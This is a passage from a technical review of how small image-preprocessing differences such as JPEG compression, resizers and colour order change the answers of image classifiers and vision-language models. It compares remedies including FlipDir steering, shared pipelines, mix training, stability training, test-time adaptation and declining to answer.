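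| Model | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Answer changed at least once in 15 versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 9.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.8% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 47.8% | 62.4% |

The paper reports no repeated runs on unaltered pictures for the two closed models, so some of their instability may be random. Random changes on 0.7% of runs would be enough to produce GPT-5.5's figure, and changes on 1.6% would produce Claude Opus 4.8's. The two open models, Qwen and Gemma, ran without randomness.

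Some evidence suggests that GPT-5.5's changes were not all random. Qwen3-VL-8B also changed its answer on 31 of the 41 questions where GPT-5.5 did, compared with about 20 expected if the two models' changes were unrelated. However, difficult questions could produce the same overlap, because an uncertain model's answers may also vary more between runs.

The closed models in all these studies now have successors: OpenAI has GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic has Claude Fable 5.2 and Google has Gemini 4, while Res-Bench tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The successors may be more stable, since the more accurate models in the table above changed their answers less often. But four models are too few to rely on that pattern, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 have almost the same accuracy even though one is twice as unstable as the other.

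### Does JPEG quality matter?

The answer depends heavily on the test. In VLM-RobustBench, JPEG compression at quality 20, which leaves visible blocks, lowered MMBench accuracy by only 0.3 points for the Qwen models and 0.6 for the InternVL models. In VisFlip, two rounds of much milder compression, at qualities between 72 and 95, changed at least one answer for 43.6% of physics questions in Qwen3-VL-8B and 66.4% in Gemma-3-12B.

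Several differences between the tests probably contribute to the gap. Saxena and colleagues compressed each picture once per quality level and asked for a single-letter answer. Jung and colleagues tried up to 15 versions to find one that changed the answer, counted switches from one wrong answer to another, and used questions that require written reasoning. When Saxena and colleagues asked two Qwen models to reason step by step, the average accuracy loss over all 133 image changes rose only slightly, from about 1.9 to 2.5 points in one model and from 2.5 to 3.2 in the other. Longer answers alone therefore do not seem to explain the gap, at least for accuracy.

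JPEG quality can also change which model looks best. In *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile*, Feng, Lian and colleagues (2025) ranked nine models on a task from the BLINK benchmark, in which the model decides which of two marked points is closer to the camera. The ranking changed considerably depending on whether the images were saved at quality 70, 80, 90 or the default setting. On MME, a broader test that relies more on knowledge, only one pair of models changed places.

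A change in rank can come from very few answers. In the study's default results for the BLINK task, the models in second to sixth place scored between 75.3% and 77.7%. These scores correspond to a test of 85 questions, so second and sixth place differ by only two answers. Feng and colleagues published ranks for the compression test, not accuracies, so the size of the effect is unknown. Their advice to keep the JPEG quality constant or use lossless files is sound whatever the size of the effect, since a benchmark this small cannot distinguish models with such close scores.

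### Where do the answers diverge?

Jung and colleagues also examined how a small change in the picture leads to a different answer. In one example, Qwen3-VL-8B generated the same text for two nearly identical pictures of a robot until it produced "a new task" for one and "another task" for the other. Both phrases were reasonable, but the reasoning that followed led to different answers.

At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the margin is the gap between the two highest probabilities. For answers that had changed between two versions of a picture, Jung and colleagues gave the model each version with the same preceding text and checked whether it chose the same next token. Of the 2,775 tokens that differed, 93.0% had a margin below 0.3, compared with 11.7% of the 88,071 tokens that stayed the same. About one in five low-margin tokens therefore differed,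 compared with one in 400 of the others. The linear margin model for classifiers would predict this pattern if applied to each token in turn.

Yet the model's confidence on the original picture was almost useless for predicting whether its answer would change. The probability of a change stayed between 0.48 and 0.60 whatever the margin in the original run. One possible reason is that a long answer contains many uncertain tokens, most of which do not affect the conclusion. Testing several versions of a picture gives a better warning than confidence. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that models were much more likely to be right on questions where their answers stayed the same, and that the stability of small open models helped predict whether large closed ones would be right.

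The direction of the change inside the model seems to matter more than its size. Jung and colleagues compared the model's internal state, a list of several thousand numbers, just before it began to answer. Picture changes that altered the answer moved this state about as far as those that did not (15.2 against 15.6 on average), but in different directions. The movements also shared a few main directions. In Qwen3-VL-8B, with 255 pictures of robots seen through a smudged lens, eight directions out of 4,096 accounted for about half of the total squared movement, compared with 4.7% for random data. Part of this similarity may come from the smudges, which affect every picture in a similar way.

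### Steering the model back

The remedy that Jung and colleagues propose, FlipDir, removes part of the internal state that lies along these directions. If *h* is the current state and the columns of *U* are the eight directions, the new state is

h′ = h − α U Uᵀ h

where α sets the strength, from 0 for no change to 1 for complete removal. The correction starts when the token margin falls below 0.3 and stops when it rises above 0.7, so it leaves confident steps alone. This gate improved the results in all six settings in which the researchers tested it.

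FlipDir restored the original answer in 44% to 67% of the cases where changing the picture had altered it. It also changed 6% to 30% of the answers to unaltered pictures. Of the four methods, it had the highest combined score for recovering and preserving answers in all 18 settings, beating the strongest alternative by 2.8 points on average. The researchers estimate that it adds about 8% to the computation needed to write an answer.

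Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often answers change in the first place. If a share *q* of altered pictures would change the answer, FlipDir repairs a fraction *F* of them but disturbs a fraction 1 − *N* of the rest, where *N* is the share of stable answers it preserves. It reduces the total number of changed answers only if

q > (1 − N) / (1 − N + F)

| Model and pictures, exposure changes | Stable answers preserved (*N*) | Changed answers restored (*F*) | Minimum *q* for a net benefit |
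|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, robots | 93.2% | 67.3% | 9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, physics | 87.9% | 64.5% | 16% |
| Gemma-3-12B, robots | 87.8% | 55.0% | 18% |
| Gemma-3-12B, physics | 69.1% | 50.0% | 38% |

A single exposure change alters somewhere between 3.2% and 47.6% of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers to the physics questions, so it is unclear whether FlipDir would help. The calculation compares corrected answers with uncorrected originals. A company that applied FlipDir to every picture might get more consistent answers than the range suggests, because the method could change the answers for two versions of a picture in the same way.

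FlipDir also restores the original answer when that answer was wrong, so it may not improve accuracy. It needs examples of changed answers for each model, dataset and type of picture change. It also needs access to the model's internal state, which outside users of GPT-5.5 or Claude do not have.

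## What reduces the sensitivity, and at what cost?

FlipDir is meant to correct an answer after a change in the picture has affected it. Preventing the change is usually simpler, because most preprocessing is ordinary code that a team can copy, test and keep fixed. If the team doesn't control that code, it can train the network to tolerate several versions of the preprocessing, or run several versions and compare the answers.

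### Making the pipelines match

The most reliable method is to ship the preprocessing code with the network. *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of DINOv2 for Large-Scale Font Classification* describes one function that converts an image to RGB, pads it to a square, resizes it and normalises it. Batch tests, direct calls and the hosted service all use this function, so nobody has to rewrite the steps from a description.

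Shared preprocessing code can still produce different pixels if the libraries under it differ. Pillow uses different versions of libjpeg on different systems, and torchvision changed its default resizing in version 0.17. A team therefore has to pin the version of every library that processes the images. The drawback is that pinned libraries don't receive security updates automatically, so someone has to test and approve each update.

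Stored reference inputs make such tests quick. The team keeps a few dozen image files and the exact numbers the original pipeline produced after each step, and any new version has to reproduce those numbers. Almost any resizer would pass on a photo of smooth sky, so the files should include sharp edges between strong colours, fine stripes, a photo with an orientation tag and one with an embedded colour profile. The same code should reproduce the numbers exactly, but a rewrite in another language can reasonably differ by one grey level because of rounding.

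Some corrections can move into the network itself. Suppose a network needs values from −1 to 1, but the device supplies values *x* from 0 to 1. The correct input is 2*x* − 1. For a filter in the first layer with weights *W*,

Σ W(2x − 1) = Σ (2W)x − Σ W

so doubling the weights and subtracting their original sum gives the same result. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, use this method for any fault that rescales or shifts a colour channel, and reorder the weights to undo swapped colours. The correction is exact for transformers that cut the image into separate patches, and slightly wrong at the borders for convolutions that surround the image with zeros. It can't repair a crude resize, which has already discarded detail.

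### Comparing outputs step by step

Qiu and colleagues built ML-EXray to find faults on the device where the network will run. The developer adds a few lines to the app, which then logs the output of each preprocessing function and of the network. The tool replays the same images through a correct reference pipeline on a workstation and compares the accuracy. If the app is less accurate, the tool compares the two logs layer by layer, using

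normalised error = root-mean-square difference / (largest value − smallest value in the layer's output)

A large error at the network's input points to preprocessing, while a sudden jump in error at a later layer points to that layer. Short test functions then check for specific faults. For example, one swaps red and blue in the app's output and checks whether it now matches the reference.

The tool reduced a preprocessing check from 25 lines of code to 4. Routine logging added at most 3 milliseconds per image and about 4 megabytes of memory. A full layer-by-layer log took from 14 to more than 100 seconds, but a developer needs one only after a problem appears. Besides preprocessing errors, the tool exposed two previously unknown faults in the software that ran 8-bit networks on phones, each of which could reduce a classifier's accuracy to zero.

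If the inputs match and the answers still differ, the cause is the network or the software that runs it. In *DeltaNN*, Louloudakis, Gibson and colleagues (2023) converted three classifiers between four software frameworks, always with the recommended preprocessing. Of 36 conversions, 11 failed outright and 15 produced a network that gave different answers on some images. In 11 of those 15, more than 35% of the answers changed. Changing the compiler's optimisation level altered no answers.

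In one of the milder cases, a converted Inception-v3 disagreed with the original on 4% of images. The layer-by-layer comparison showed that the converter had changed the weights by 0.0003 on average. When the researchers copied the original weights back, every disagreement disappeared.

Both tools need a correct reference, which app developers often lack. Li, Cai and colleagues tested whether an AI agent, Claude Opus 5.5, could manage without one. They gave it a network's weights, some images and a limited number of runs, and asked it to find and repair any fault by editing the weights. The possible faults included swapped colours, inverted brightness and rotated images. The agent repaired 123 of 162 faulty models and left all 21 sound ones alone. It also repaired all 15 models with five types of fault that no prepared script covered. The researchers then wrote a script based on the agent's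 earlier solutions, and it repaired 4 of those 15.

However, the agent missed faults that lowered a vision transformer's accuracy by only one to three points. Changing the decoder or resizer usually lowers accuracy by about that much or less, so the method is better suited to catching serious errors than ordinary differences. The researchers advise comparing with the original model whenever it is available.

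### Finding the first step that differs

Suppose a team trains a classifier with Pillow and torchvision, and its phone app uses OpenCV. The test file is a PNG, which has only one correct decoding. It is eight pixels wide, and every row contains two orange stripes on black:

black, orange, orange, black, black, orange, orange, black

The orange is (220, 140, 60). Both pipelines shrink the row to two pixels with "bilinear" resizing and then normalise the values. The table shows an orange pixel after decoding and the first pixel of the smaller row after each later step. In the last column, each step on the phone uses the reference pipeline's output from the previous step as its input.

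| Step | Reference | Phone | Phone step, given the reference's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode | 220, 140, 60 | 60, 140, 220 | 60, 140, 220 |
| Resize | 118, 75, 32 | 60, 140, 220 | 220, 140, 60 |
| Normalise | −0.10, −0.72, −1.25 | −1.09, 0.42, 2.03 | −0.10, −0.72, −1.25 |

The pipelines first differ at decoding. Reversing the phone's three values makes them match, so the app has swapped red and blue. The swap affects every later step, so the phone's own column can't show whether those steps work. The last column shows that the resizer also differs and that the normalisation is correct.

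The phone's resizer returned pure orange because its fixed kernel used only the two orange pixels around the output position. OpenCV's "area" method would give (110, 70, 30), which still differs from the reference by up to eight levels. An exact match requires code that stretches the kernel as Pillow does. Once the PNG matches, the team can repeat the test with a JPEG, and any difference that remains after decoding comes from the JPEG decoder.

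### When matching is impossible

A developer can't reprogram a hardware decoder to copy Pillow's arithmetic, and decoding in software instead takes more time and battery power. Photos from users' own phones are harder still to standardise, because each phone has already applied its own colour processing and compression. In the phone study by Cidon and colleagues, using raw photos helped only slightly, and only two of the five phones could save raw photos.

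Better preprocessing also can't make one sensor record what another would have recorded. Even with the best pipeline Gao and colleagues tested, the error on handheld ultrasound images was 6.9 times the error on hospital scans. Pitchai Muthu (2026), in *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models*, therefore advises makers of industrial devices to check the camera's stability and colour processing on the final hardware before setting any decision thresholds. The advice is sensible, but the paper contains no new measurements.

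### Training on several pipelines

If a network will be used with several decoders and resizers, it can be trained on images processed by all of them. In mix training, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2021, the software picks a decoder or resizer at random throughout training. The next table compares ResNet-50s on six resizers. "Spread" is the standard deviation of the six accuracies.

| Resizer in training | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Spread |
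|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow bilinear | 72.09 | 76.57 | 2.02 |
| OpenCV bilinear | 75.25 | 76.68 | 0.63 |
| Pillow nearest | 74.87 | 76.06 | 0.46 |
| Random choice | 75.79 | 76.44 | 0.27 |

Mix training raised the worst result by 3.7 points compared with training on Pillow's bilinear images alone, but lowered accuracy on Pillow's bilinear images by 0.4 points. Training only on OpenCV's bilinear images gave much of the same benefit, with a worst result 0.5 points below that of mix training.

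For decoders, the spread was 0.065 points with mix training and 0.36 to 0.66 with a single decoder. This result is less convincing because the improvement comes almost entirely from the FFmpeg scores, some of which are probably mislabelled.

The tests also seem to use only decoders and resizers that the mixed networks were trained with, so they don't show how these networks would perform with unfamiliar ones. They don't show how many individual answers still change, either.

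Mix training doesn't increase the computation needed to run the network. During training, the software has to support every decoder and resizer, or the team has to prepare the images in advance. Wang and colleagues stored theirs as arrays of numbers. At one byte per value, 1.2 million training images of 224 by 224 pixels take up about 180 gigabytes, so versions for six resizers need more than a terabyte.

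### Stability training

Another approach is to penalise the network whenever its output changes. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, minimised

L(x, x′) = L₀(x) + α D(f(x), f(x′))

Here *x* is a training image and x′ is a copy with random noise. L₀ is the ordinary training error, *D* measures how much the network's two outputs differ, and α sets the strength of the penalty. For a classifier that gives class *j* the probability P(j | x),

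D = −Σⱼ P(j | x) log P(j | x′)

If the network gives "husky" and "malamute" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on the clean image but 0.6 and 0.4 on the noisy copy, *D* is 0.55. If the noisy copy also got 0.9 and 0.1, *D* would be 0.33.

Stability training computes the ordinary error L₀ only on the clean image. Zheng and colleagues found that training on noisy copies in the usual way made the network worse at its original task. In a test of ranking similar images, training with strong noise lowered the score from 7,312 to 5,065, whereas stability training raised it slightly, to 7,368.

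They then tested the Inception classifier on ImageNet:

| Test images | Ordinary training | Stability training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.8% | 77.9% |
| JPEG quality 50 | 75.1% | 75.7% |
| JPEG quality 10 | 61.1% | 67.9% |

The gain was large only for severely compressed images, which count as corruptions. At quality 50 it was 0.6 points, and it may be even smaller for ordinary preprocessing differences.

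Stability training runs the network on two images instead of one, which adds considerable computation. To avoid most of this extra computation, Zheng and colleagues first trained the network normally, then applied the penalty while adjusting only the final layers. *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training* (Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff, 2019) compared the method with simply adding distorted images to the training set. Stability training did as well or better on specific distortions, and more consistently improved robustness to types and strengths of distortion not used in training.

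Cidon and colleagues adapted the method to phones. They fine-tuned MobileNetV2 on Samsung photos, used different kinds of altered copy as x′, and measured instability between Samsung and iPhone photos. They tried two versions of *D*, one based on the distance between embeddings and the other on predicted probabilities.

| Altered copy | Instability, embedding distance | Instability, probabilities |
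|---|---|---|
| iPhone photo of the same picture | 3.91% | 6.32% |
| One of ten iPhone photos per class | 4.22% | 5.72% |
| Simulated changes in colour, contrast and compression | 5.12% | 4.52% |
| Random noise | 5.12% | 4.82% |
| None (ordinary fine-tuning) | 7.22% | 6.62% |

The paper's abstract reports a 75% reduction, but the best result is only 46% below ordinary fine-tuning with the same network design. The 75% figure seems to compare 3.91% on two phones with the original 14–17% on five. That comparison also includes the benefit of ordinary fine-tuning.

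The sample also appears to be small, since all the percentages are close to multiples of 1/332, which suggests about 332 test pictures. If so, the best method left 13 unstable pictures and ordinary fine-tuning left 24, while the first two results in the embedding column differ by a single picture. The evidence is therefore stronger for stability training in general than for any particular version of it.

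The version with simulated changes is probably the most practical, because it needs no photos from the new phone. Ten photos per class added up to only 50 for these five classes, but would add up to 10,000 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

### Augmentation and test-time adaptation

In *SysNoise*, data augmentation, which adds altered pictures to the training set, generally made ResNet-50 more robust to a new decoder but not to a new resizer. Adversarial training helped with neither.

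Test-time adaptation changes the network while it is in use. The best-known method, TENT, comes from *Tent* (2020) and works on a network's normalisation layers. In batch normalisation, such a layer subtracts a channel's average and divides by its spread, using values that normally stay fixed after training. TENT recalculates both from each batch of incoming images. It then adjusts the layer's scale and shift to make the predictions more confident, by reducing their entropy,

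H = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ

where pⱼ is the probability of class *j*. Entropy is zero when the network gives one class a probability of 1. The method needs no labels, which makes it attractive for an app in unknown conditions.

In *SysNoise*, it mostly made things worse. The table gives average accuracy drops in points, without and then with TENT.

| Network | Decoder | Resizing | Colour round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
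| ResNet-50 | 0.98, 4.81 | 0.75, 4.67 | 0.09, 3.78 |
| MobileNetV2 | 1.39, 5.58 | 1.48, 2.26 | 0.07, 0.77 |
| ViT-Base | 0.61, 1.71 | 0.43, 1.07 | 0.93, 0.90 |
| Swin-Base | 0.11, 5.98 | 0.21, 3.43 | 0.97, 2.68 |

Part of this loss probably comes from the adaptation itself rather than the decoder. *SysNoise* lists the same starting accuracy with and without TENT, so the drops seem to include any harm that TENT does to unchanged images. For ResNet-50, the colour round trip can serve as a rough control because it barely lowers accuracy without TENT. With TENT, accuracy drops by 3.78 points, which suggests that adaptation alone accounts for about 3.7. Subtracting this from the decoder drop of 4.81 leaves 1.1, close to the 0.98-point drop without TENT.

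The same calculation for MobileNetV2 leaves 4.9 points, far more than the original 1.39, so adaptation alone can't explain every result. Running TENT on unchanged images would settle the question.

Other studies found that adaptation can harm a network when little has changed. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) tested three methods on 75 combinations of corruption and severity. TENT raised accuracy by 13.3 points on average, but each method lowered it in six or seven of the combinations. These were mostly mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus, where the unadapted network was already at least 90% accurate. Li, Cai and colleagues report that generic adaptation lowered the scores of models that had no fault.

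Sampling error is one likely reason. Suppose a channel's average varies between images with a standard deviation of 1. The average over a batch of 64 images is then typically off by 1/√64, or 0.125. If a new decoder shifts the true average by only 0.01, recalculating the average from that batch introduces a much larger error than it removes. Sampling error can't explain the losses of the Swin transformers, which normally don't use batch averages. The entropy step is the more likely cause of those losses, since it can increase a model's confidence in wrong answers.

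*DELTA* (2023) reports that TENT performs much worse with small batches, which matters for a phone app that may classify one photo at a time. Nado, Padhy and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* (2020) that recalculating the averages also makes each prediction depend on the other images in the batch. The same photo could then get different answers depending on which photos arrive with it.

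### Averaging several versions or declining to answer

A program can also prepare an image in several ways, run the network on each version and average the scores. Suppose differences in preprocessing move the husky's margin of 0.02 by random amounts with a standard deviation of 0.02. A single version then has a 15.9% chance, Φ(−1), of giving the wrong breed. Averaging *k* independent versions divides the standard deviation by √*k*, so the chance falls to 2.3% with four versions and 0.13% with nine.

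Averaging over versions made from the same decoded photo leaves the decoder's effect in place, because the versions are not independent. Averaging over several resizers would make two devices agree more closely only if both could run the same resizers, and then they could simply use the same one. Averaging is more useful for small shifts and crops, where no single version is correct. It multiplies the computation by the number of versions. Nado and colleagues instead averaged ten separately trained networks, which improved results on corrupted images but also requires training all ten.

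Alternatively, the program can decline to answer when the versions disagree, and ask for another photo or refer the case to a person. In the earlier example of 10,000 images, pipelines A and B gave different answers on 600. If the program answers only the other 9,400, its accuracy on them is 78.3%, compared with 76.0% for A alone on all 10,000. It avoids 360 wrong answers but gives up 240 right ones, and 2,040 wrong answers remain because both pipelines make the same mistake.

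Agreement carries some information about correctness, as Rosenfeld and colleagues found for vision-language models. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) similarly estimates whether an answer is right from its stability across changes in image style. Another rule takes less computation because it needs only one run. It accepts an answer only if the answer's margin is more than twice the largest change in any score that the team found in tests.

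Some apps can show several answers instead of choosing one. When Cidon and colleagues counted a photo as correct if the right class was among the top three, both accuracy and instability improved by about 30%. Users then have to pick the right answer themselves.

### Choosing a remedy

A team that controls both pipelines should match their preprocessing first, since this removes the difference without changing the network. The other remedies are for differences that remain. Antialiased network layers, fixed visual configurations and FlipDir address narrower problems and require changes to the network or access to its internals.

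| Remedy | What it needs | What it fixes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared code and fixed library versions | Control of both pipelines | Decoder, resizer and colour differences | Maintenance; sometimes slower decoding |
| Reference inputs and step-by-step comparison | A correct reference pipeline | Nothing directly, but locates errors and mismatches | A few lines of code; extra logging during tests |
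| Correction in the first layer | Access to the weights; a known fault | Wrong number range or colour order | Almost nothing |
| Mix training | Retraining with the expected decoders and resizers | Accuracy differences between those versions | Up to about 0.4 points in the usual pipeline; more complex training |
| Stability training | Fine-tuning; ideally photos from several devices | Some camera and compression differences | Extra training computation |
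| TENT | Batches of images; adjustable weights | Strong corruptions | Often several points of accuracy when the change is small |
| Averaging versions | Several preprocessed copies | Independent variation, such as small shifts | One network run per copy |
| Declining to answer | Several copies or a tested margin | Some unstable wrong answers | Fewer answers, including some right ones; extra runs if it uses copies |
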